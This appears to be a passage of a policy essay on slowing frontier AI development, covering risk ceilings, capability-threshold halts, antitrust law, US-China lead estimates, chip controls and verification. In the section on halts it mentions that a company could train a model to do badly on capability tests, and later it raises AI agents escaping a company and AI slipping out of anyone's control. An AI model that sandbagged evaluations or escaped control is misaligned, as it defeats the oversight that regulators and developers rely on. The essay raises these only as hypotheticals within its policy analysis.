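A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under a risk ceiling, outside assessors would examine a company's safety case and estimate the risk. If the estimate were above the ceiling, the company would have to slow down or make its work safer.

Gan's model takes its base case from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which has three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the example, a safety-case regime cuts that chance to about 40%. All these figures are the group's judgments.

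If the risk is spread evenly over the 18 months and among the companies, a 75% total means that each company runs a risk of about 2.5% a month. If each ran a 1% risk a month instead, the total over the same period would be 42%, close to the group's figure. But if the ceiling slowed development so much that the takeoff lasted 36 months, and each company used its full 1% every month, the total would be 66%. A monthly ceiling limits the total risk only if the dangerous period stays short or the companies' risk falls well below the ceiling.

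*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a risk ceiling that has a smaller effect. The ceiling reduces the risk at home from 75% to 65%, but only if no foreign rival keeps racing.

In principle, a risk ceiling rewards care better than a cap or a wait, because a company with safer methods can advance faster without exceeding the limit. Lifland and colleagues point out that companies would have a reason to coordinate on algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient. A company would gain nothing by moving faster if doing so pushed its estimated risk over the ceiling.

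The obvious way to cheat is to persuade an assessor that the risk is lower than it is, and the assessor would be slow to discover the error from experience. A company running a 3% risk of catastrophe each month would have a 69% chance of getting through a year without one, compared with 89% for a company running a 1% risk. A year without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which company was more dangerous, yet the more dangerous one would have avoided cutting its risk by two thirds.

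Westover, writing on the AI Futures Project's blog, opposes relying on safety cases now because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He thinks companies would press assessors to let progress continue, and the likely result would be the same dangerous development "with a stamp of approval". Assessors might also favour some companies over others. Blocking only dangerous models would also not stop a spy from stealing the methods for building one.

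He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and waiting until the edge is near before braking. Until researchers develop a better science of risk assessment, he would prefer a six-month wait before new models can do research, limits on research compute, or both. This is consistent with the group's August proposals, which treated a risk ceiling as a goal that needed preparation. His argument also applies to Anthropic's promises to delay, because they depend on "strong arguments" about catastrophic risk that may not yet be possible to make or check.

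### A halt at a stated capability level

A government could also let companies advance freely up to a certain level of capability and then make them stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an international version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, while people kept access to current, safe uses of AI.

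Amodei rejects a general halt but is more favourable to a conditional one. Lifland prefers compute caps and disagrees with Amodei about how promising "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" would be when safety and security have not improved to match.

Inspectors would test models to see whether they had reached the threshold. Lifland and colleagues suggest a general measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, along with some private tests that companies could not prepare for. A company might still submit a weakened version of its model, or train the model to do badly on the tests. Cheating would be especially rewarding under a halt because honest rivals would have stopped advancing, so a company that went undetected for six months would gain the full six months on them.

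For honest companies, speed would lose much of its value near the threshold. A developer that reached it three months early could sell the best product for three months, but then its rivals would catch up. Companies could still compete in research if the rule stopped only large training runs. Lifland warns of a "software overhang", in which companies keep discovering better algorithms during a halt and use them all at once when it ends. A government that wanted to prevent this would also have to limit research, which would again require tracking compute.

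### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree among themselves to slow down, even if each would accept a slower pace if its rivals did too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing any benefits. Violations can lead to large fines and prison sentences, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

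Concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that this would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said the argument belonged in Congress. AI companies would have a stronger defence if they agreed on a common safety test, because courts usually weigh the benefits of technical standards. An agreement to delay training by two months looks much more like a limit on output.

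Informal support from officials does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tolerated their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord would probably not protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree on a pace.

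Companies can legally lobby together for a law that slows them all, and each can decide independently to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh describe a pattern in which the firm in front races until it is a certain distance beyond safety knowledge, then waits until either its rival or safety knowledge catches up. The firm behind always races. Each firm can follow this pattern without an agreement, but only if it can see the other's progress. Sharing that information directly might create antitrust problems.

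A government can make coordination legal without making it compulsory. The US Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participating companies a legal defence against antitrust claims. Congress could create a similar exemption for AI. The exemption might be enough if each company wanted to slow down on the condition that its rivals did too. Otherwise the government would have to impose the limit.

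The government's existing authority to limit the pace directly is doubtful. Lifland and colleagues think it could require a slowdown today with little preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability, and estimated that a new law and the regulations to enforce it would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The June order against Anthropic shows that an administration can act quickly on doubtful authority, but courts are more likely to uphold a lasting limit if Congress has clearly authorized it.

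### Would a limit keep the leader in front?

Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and would revise his proposals if they got in the company's way. In September, Karpf accused Amodei of trusting the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei answered that charge at least in part in his next essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also says that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI.

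Compulsory rules can still favour the company in front, depending on when they take effect. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and a limit cuts the pace of progress to a third. The table gives the gap in capability as the number of months it would take to close at the old pace.

| Limit | Gap in capability after three months | Time the follower then needs to close it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months of work | 3 months |
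| Slows both companies from the same day | 3 months of work | 9 months |
| Slows each company once it reaches the leader's present level | 1 month of work | 3 months |
| Stops each company at the leader's present level | None | None |

A uniform slowdown triples the leader's time advantage because the follower must cover the same distance at a third of the speed. If the limit instead depends on capability, the follower keeps its full speed for three months and closes most of the gap.

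Karpf's objection is therefore strong against a uniform cap that starts on a fixed date but weak against a halt at a capability level. Amodei's interest in capability thresholds doesn't rule out the suspicion that he wants to protect Anthropic's lead. He would let a company continue once its safety and security had improved enough, and Anthropic may expect to meet that condition first. A legislature worried about this could make the company with the most capable model wait longer than its rivals.

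### Would developers use the time well?

Slowing down reduces risk only if somebody uses the extra time. In September, Amodei wrote that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause might come too early, when safety work achieves less and nobody yet knows when the critical period will be. It favors limits that a government can adjust as it learns more, such as a cap that rises over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that even with such limits, a regulator has to commit to a rule before it knows how productive safety research will be.

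A law could directly require some of the safety work, as the AI Futures Project's 25% minimum would. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether the compute for that work should come from customers or from capability research. In his base case, taking it from customers and doing much of the safety work early cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. When the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. The best rule he tested that also took compute from capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

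This result is only weak evidence against long delays, because Gan's regulator can delay each capability only for a limited time. It also assumes that more compute reliably produces more safety knowledge, and Westover's doubts about safety cases make that less certain. Still, a government that will accept only a short delay should give at least as much attention to the amount of safety research as to the speed of development.

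### Is AI research speeding up enough to need a limit?

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, assess whether the government should slow the use of AI in AI research. They find that models are quickly improving at the skills this research requires. The length of the software tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months, and METR, using a simple forecast, projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But they think it is unclear whether automation has sped up overall progress yet. As of August 2026, an independent index by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. Shortages of compute or diminishing returns to research could keep progress at its current rate.

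Fist and Khan recommend preparing for a slowdown without imposing one yet. They want measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be low. If a slowdown became necessary, the government would identify the kinds of automated research that posed severe risks. It would then encourage companies to move staff and compute from that research to safety work and to wider use of existing AI. The Institute for Progress makes 23 recommendations in its full report, including joint guidelines with other countries on managing the risks.

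Google DeepMind gave sceptics further evidence in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

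At the end of November, however, DeepMind's chief, Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Constantin notes that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. DeepMind's October report deserves more weight than an executive's remark in an interview because it gave measurements, but those might not yet reflect a very recent acceleration. Anthropic's experience may also differ from Google's.

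This uncertainty matters more for some limits than for others. A waiting period slows developers substantially only if new models do accelerate AI research. If they add little, researchers can work almost as well with older models. A compute cap slows research whether people or AI systems are doing it, so a government that imposes one too early gives up more of AI's benefits than it would with a waiting period.

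## Does the reason for speed return when the rivals are abroad?

If Congress capped research compute or delayed new models, the law would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but not the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A careful developer could then apply its old argument to countries instead of companies, saying that advanced AI is coming anyway, the leading country will shape it, and China would shape it badly, so the United States has to stay ahead. Amodei was already making this argument at Davos in January.

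The change also gives the government a stake in the result. When it oversees two American companies, it has little reason to care which of them wins. In a race with China it is itself a competitor, because its military and economy would use the winning technology. It will therefore consider how much of its lead it would lose by adopting a safety rule, as a company does when considering a month's delay. The White House had this loss in mind when it cut its planned review of new models from 90 days to 30. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* notes that governments' ambitions for national leadership can lead them to favor faster development.

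Unlike a company, a government can restrict what a foreign rival can buy, and it can negotiate with the rival's government.

### The case for racing ahead

President Trump answered Amodei's September essay by posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Open Magazine reports that he saw the calls for a slowdown as a threat to America's lead over China. The slogan follows the same reasoning as the models of company races. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, second place is worth little, and extra safety at home cannot make up for losing.

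The case for speed depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December analysis by a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, treats this as the fundamental question. AI systems that build their own successors might give the leading country a decisive advantage, or their effects might arrive gradually. If they arrive gradually, a country that loses three months of its lead can win them back.

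Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that there are two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Leavy thinks China already leads in open models, citing three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Amodei's plan assumes that a developer can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which nobody can do once other people have copied it.

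Leavy is right that such rules fit badly with open models, but this is more an objection to what the rules require than to a slower pace. If the law permitted it, an American company could publish a strong open model while its frontier training ran at half speed. His other objection, that a country which slows down may lose the race to superintelligence, depends on how large the country's lead is and how quickly a slowdown would erase it.

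### How far ahead is the United States?

The most detailed public estimate of the gap between Chinese and American AI comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI used a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats AI models as students and test tasks as questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. CAISI applied it to 35 models and 16 sets of tasks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. The American model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled was OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

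On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about twelve times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

The tests DeepSeek chose for itself suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that developers had never seen. On one of these private tests, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known public test of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but committing to the tests beforehand makes it harder to bias the results.

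Epoch AI reaches a similar figure with its own index of capabilities. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record. Since 3% is higher than 2.7%, the two figures probably come from different measures. Both are consistent with an eight-month gap, because when the best models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, a model from last year may score only a few points less.

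All these estimates compare released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger unreleased ones, so the American lead in research may be longer than the lead in products. But CAISI's figure is seven months old, and there are signs that the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones. That figure covers open models from every country, but many of the strongest are Chinese.

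### What would a year at half speed cost?

Suppose the leading country is eight months ahead and runs at half speed for a year, so it makes six months of progress. A follower at full speed makes twelve, and the lead shrinks to two months.

The follower may not be able to keep up that speed. Suppose a third of its usual progress, or four months a year, comes from copying the leader. If the leader advances half as fast, there is half as much new work to copy, so the follower makes ten months of progress and the lead falls to four months. If instead there is no copying, but tighter chip controls cut the follower to three quarters of its usual speed, it makes nine months of progress and the lead falls to five. The table adds a case with both effects, in which the controls slow only the follower's own work, and shows what happens if the leader stays at half speed for a second year.

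| Follower's situation | Its progress in the first year | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 months | 2 months | Follower is 4 months ahead |
| A third of its usual progress is copied | 10 months | 4 months | Level |
| Chip controls cut its speed to three quarters | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Copying and chip controls | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |

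A leader that works at half speed for two years is delayed by one year, the least that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing down. With an eight-month lead, it would fall behind a follower that kept its full speed, but not one that chip controls slowed as much as they do in the example.

A lead is worth giving up if the country gains enough safety in return, and the condition from the earlier worked example shows how much is enough. Suppose a head start helps a country as much as Gan assumed it helps a company. A country that is eight months ahead then has a 65% chance of being first, and one that is two months ahead has a 54% chance. If a Chinese victory would be 20 percentage points more likely to end in catastrophe, the year at half speed reduces total risk when it lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI by more than about 4 points. The threshold falls to 2.5 points with copying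 and 1.8 with chip controls. In the earlier example, one month of safety work was worth one point, so six extra months might well be enough. All these inputs are guesses, but they show that a slowdown can make sense even if it gives up most of the lead.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, reason in a similar way. They argue that the present gap matters less than the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. To estimate it, one has to know how much of China's progress is homegrown, from its own chips, talent and data, and how much comes from the United States.

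### Does slowing down at home slow China too?

The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing American AI development would slow Chinese companies too. In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues argue that these companies would have worse algorithms and models to steal, and less capable American models to distil, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The group would therefore accept starting with a domestic rule and trying to extend it to other countries later, although its own long-term plan begins with an international agreement.

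The size of the effect depends on how much Chinese developers copy, which nobody outside those companies seems to have measured. Anthropic claimed in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). tilmanr and Schaeffer also consider distillation especially important, partly because American companies could do something about it. They list smuggled chips, espionage, and Chinese researchers' use of American models in their work among other American contributions.

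Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also borrow from Chinese companies and now build products on their open models. If Chinese companies also contribute ideas that Americans use, it is too simple to say that American companies lead and Chinese companies advance by copying them.

The example in the table also places the effect too early. A follower eight months behind can keep copying what the leader has already done even if the leader stops today, and it runs out of things to copy only as it catches up. A domestic slowdown might therefore do little to slow China in the first few months and much more later, when the lead is already short. China's reliance on copying may keep it from overtaking the United States, but it is less likely to preserve a comfortable US lead.

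Better security at American companies would protect the lead more directly. If it prevented all copying, the follower in the example would make eight months of progress a year, and a leader that ran at half speed for a year would still be six months ahead instead of four. The two policies partly replace each other, because a company's slowdown also slows its rivals only if they copy from it. Security work like Anthropic's during its six-week delay helps keep a lead that the whole country could later use for safety work.

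### Can chip controls pay for a slowdown?

Amodei wants the United States to slow down while holding China back. In his September essay he wrote that the United States should not sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and should act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. His November essay again paired "holding the line on export controls" with coordination with China. The two aims are compatible because each month that controls delay China gives American developers a month to spend on safety without falling behind.

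Anthropic supported these controls well before it wanted a slower pace. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic credits the democracies' large lead in compute to export controls and to American and allied innovation.

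Rhodium Group estimates how different policies would change the American lead in compute. In its first scenario, a deal lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies. The United States would then have seven times as much compute as Chinese firms could use in 2027, and three to five times as much by 2030. In the second scenario, the US government stops smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China. This would double the 2027 ratio from six to twelve. By 2030 the ratio could be anywhere from five to seventeen, depending mostly on how many good chips China can make itself.

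The LessWrong estimate used earlier implies that halving research compute slows progress to about 58% of its previous speed. If stricter controls halved the compute Chinese companies had for research, China would make about seven months of progress in a year instead of twelve. American developers could then spend that year at half speed and still be seven months ahead. The estimate describes a single company and ignores copying, so this rough calculation only suggests that strict controls could matter as much as the example supposes.

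In November, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule barring Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres. It also required licences for chips going to five countries where the risk of smuggling is high. Rhodium Group still expects a muddled policy somewhere between its two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

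Opponents think the controls will backfire. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, argues that they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. Nvidia earns money from selling chips to China, but Rhodium's figures give his argument some support. If China's chip industry does well, the ratio under the strict policy is five in 2030, no better than the upper end of the range under the permissive policy. The controls therefore look more useful to someone who expects the critical period within two years than to someone who expects it in ten.

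### How much of the lead do safety rules cost?

Half speed is a severe restriction, and most safety rules would slow developers much less. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the burden of the safety bills then under discussion at about 1%. He expected the next round of demands, such as outside audits and verification of chips' locations, to add "maybe another 1%". If research slows by the same percentage as the burden, a 1% burden shortens the lead by less than four days a year, and a 2% burden shortens it by about a week.

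Alexander also observed that some of the loudest people warning that safety rules would help China favour selling it Nvidia's chips. In the examples above, chip controls account for three to five months of the lead in a year, roughly 25 to 40 times the delay from a 1% burden. Not everyone who gives this warning supports the sales, and one reader wrote in the blog's comments that they opposed both the rules and the sales.

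Other readers thought 1% was far too low. One wrote that verifying the location of chips would mean redesigning how companies sell them and run data centres. Another pointed out that people worried about safety often ask for a cap on the compute in a training run, and that such a cap holds companies back more as they install more chips. These objections concern measures harsher than the ones Alexander was mainly defending. His argument works well against the claim that audits and incident reports would lead to losing the race, but it doesn't justify a 90-day waiting period or a research cap, which are meant to slow developers down.

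### A lead in what?

So far the argument has treated the lead as a single number. In his September essay, Amodei would allow American companies to slow down only by as much as they are ahead. If they slowed more than that, he fears that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it.

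Bauschard asks which capability a country would lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with the best model still needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers to field drones. One country may also have the best model while the other puts AI into more of its factories and vehicles. He would worry about a specific gap, such as a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could neither detect nor repair, but not about a rival moving up one place in a ranking of models.

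Bauschard's questions weaken but do not eliminate the case for defending every month of the lead. If AI systems soon do most of the work of designing weapons and running factories, a lead in models could become a lead in weapons and manufacturing too. Amodei's fear rests on this possibility. Bauschard answers that AI powerful enough to outweigh everything else might not stay under anyone's control. Amodei fears this about American systems but, in Bauschard's reading, assumes that Chinese systems would obey the Chinese state.

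The case for racing depends on how much worse a rival's victory would be. If the main danger is that people lose control of AI, the gap between an American and a Chinese victory may be small, since American companies have had serious accidents too. If the main danger is what a government would do with AI that obeys it, the gap could be large, and people's estimates will depend on how they judge the two governments.

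A longer lead can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Export controls that double the gap in compute would allow more time for safety work, but they could also make Chinese leaders feel they had less time to act.

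### What people in China say

Chinese officials saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt to contain China and made several accusations, including the foreign ministry's charge of "fearmongering". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling the essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI".

The state newspaper Global Times also interviewed three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, noted that China's open-source models are commercial rivals of Anthropic's. Liu Shaoshan, who heads a robotics research group in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and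 the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

Xiang's objection identifies a real difficulty with Amodei's plan. The plan is coherent from the American side, since controls protect the American lead while the two governments negotiate. But from the Chinese side, the country that is ahead is proposing a joint slowdown while taking measures to stay ahead. Critics at home made the same complaint when they noted that a uniform slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

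*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a more personal blog post, which Liu Shengyu published the day after Amodei's essay. Liu is a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run AI models efficiently. He expects AI to write this code as well as he does within a year. He keeps working because other companies would build the models anyway, and concludes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the best AI, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

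Liu speaks for himself, not for DeepSeek or the government. But he makes the careful developer's argument from the other side, with Anthropic as the careless rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, mutual distrust makes each side cut back on safety. According to Alexander, China has its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America.

In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer says Beijing's official reaction probably reflects geopolitics and could change as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

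### A hotline, and few ways to check

During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced that the two governments had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, along with steps to encourage further cooperation, in a footnote to his November essay.

A hotline could be useful if a swarm of AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other. A prompt call might keep the second government from mistaking the accident for an act of war. But a hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Each side chooses what to report, and a country that secretly doubled its research compute would not have to report it as an incident.

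A joint slowdown would need much more. According to Singer, the science of verification is still "nascent", and nobody yet knows which methods can work or which would help governments most. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asks mostly for tools of this kind.

Checking on a rival's AI development is harder between countries than between companies. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power lines, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. An inspector inside the building could find out, but might also learn valuable secrets. American companies that are trying to prevent Chinese espionage would have to admit Chinese inspectors, or trust some device that reported what the chips were doing without revealing how they did it.

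The leading country can tolerate weaker checks than the follower. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, both agree to run at half speed, and China secretly keeps to full speed. China would gain half a month every month, so it would need 16 months to catch up. If inspectors took six months to discover the cheating, the United States would still be five months ahead. If the United States cheated for six months instead, its lead would grow to eleven months, and China might never recover. China would therefore have reason to demand more thorough inspections than the United States needs for itself, and American developers would have to accept them.

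### When the overseer wants speed

The argument for government restraint depends on the government wanting restraint. In February 2026, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, instead pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. The company's terms did not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use and gave it until February 27 to agree. It threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, if it refused.

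Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and in March the department made the supply chain label official. Anthropic went to court. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said preserved similar limits. The break between Anthropic and the government was not complete, as Singer still described Anthropic in September as one of the companies powering the US government's adoption of advanced AI.

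The dispute was about how the military could use a finished model, not how fast Anthropic should build the next one, so it is indirect evidence about pacing. But it shows what can happen when a developer's caution conflicts with what the government wants. Anthropic kept its restriction and was penalized, and a competitor was ready to take its place. A government with several suppliers can turn to whichever sets the fewest conditions, much as the least careful developer sets the level of risk in Polborn's model.

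The threat to use the Defense Production Act is especially awkward for supporters of pacing, because they might need the same law to protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust claims. A president who preferred speed could try to use the act to demand work that a company thought unsafe. Approval powers have the same weakness, because an official who can hold back a model can also offer to release it if the company drops a safeguard.

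Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, responded on the day of the deadline that people's safety and rights should not depend on rules a company sets for itself. He wanted lawmakers to make such limits law. Unlike an agreement with the executive, a statute would bind both the department and a careful developer's rivals, which would protect that developer. In September, Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time. The Democrats have since won control of Congress, but a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins can still veto a limit on the pace of development.

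Less than four months after the ultimatum, the same administration took two Claude models off the market for national security reasons. A developer that promises to slow down once the government requires it must plan for officials who may order it to stop at one point and speed up at another. Until a law settles the matter, the developer needs its own limits, which it will keep even if the government asks it to drop them.
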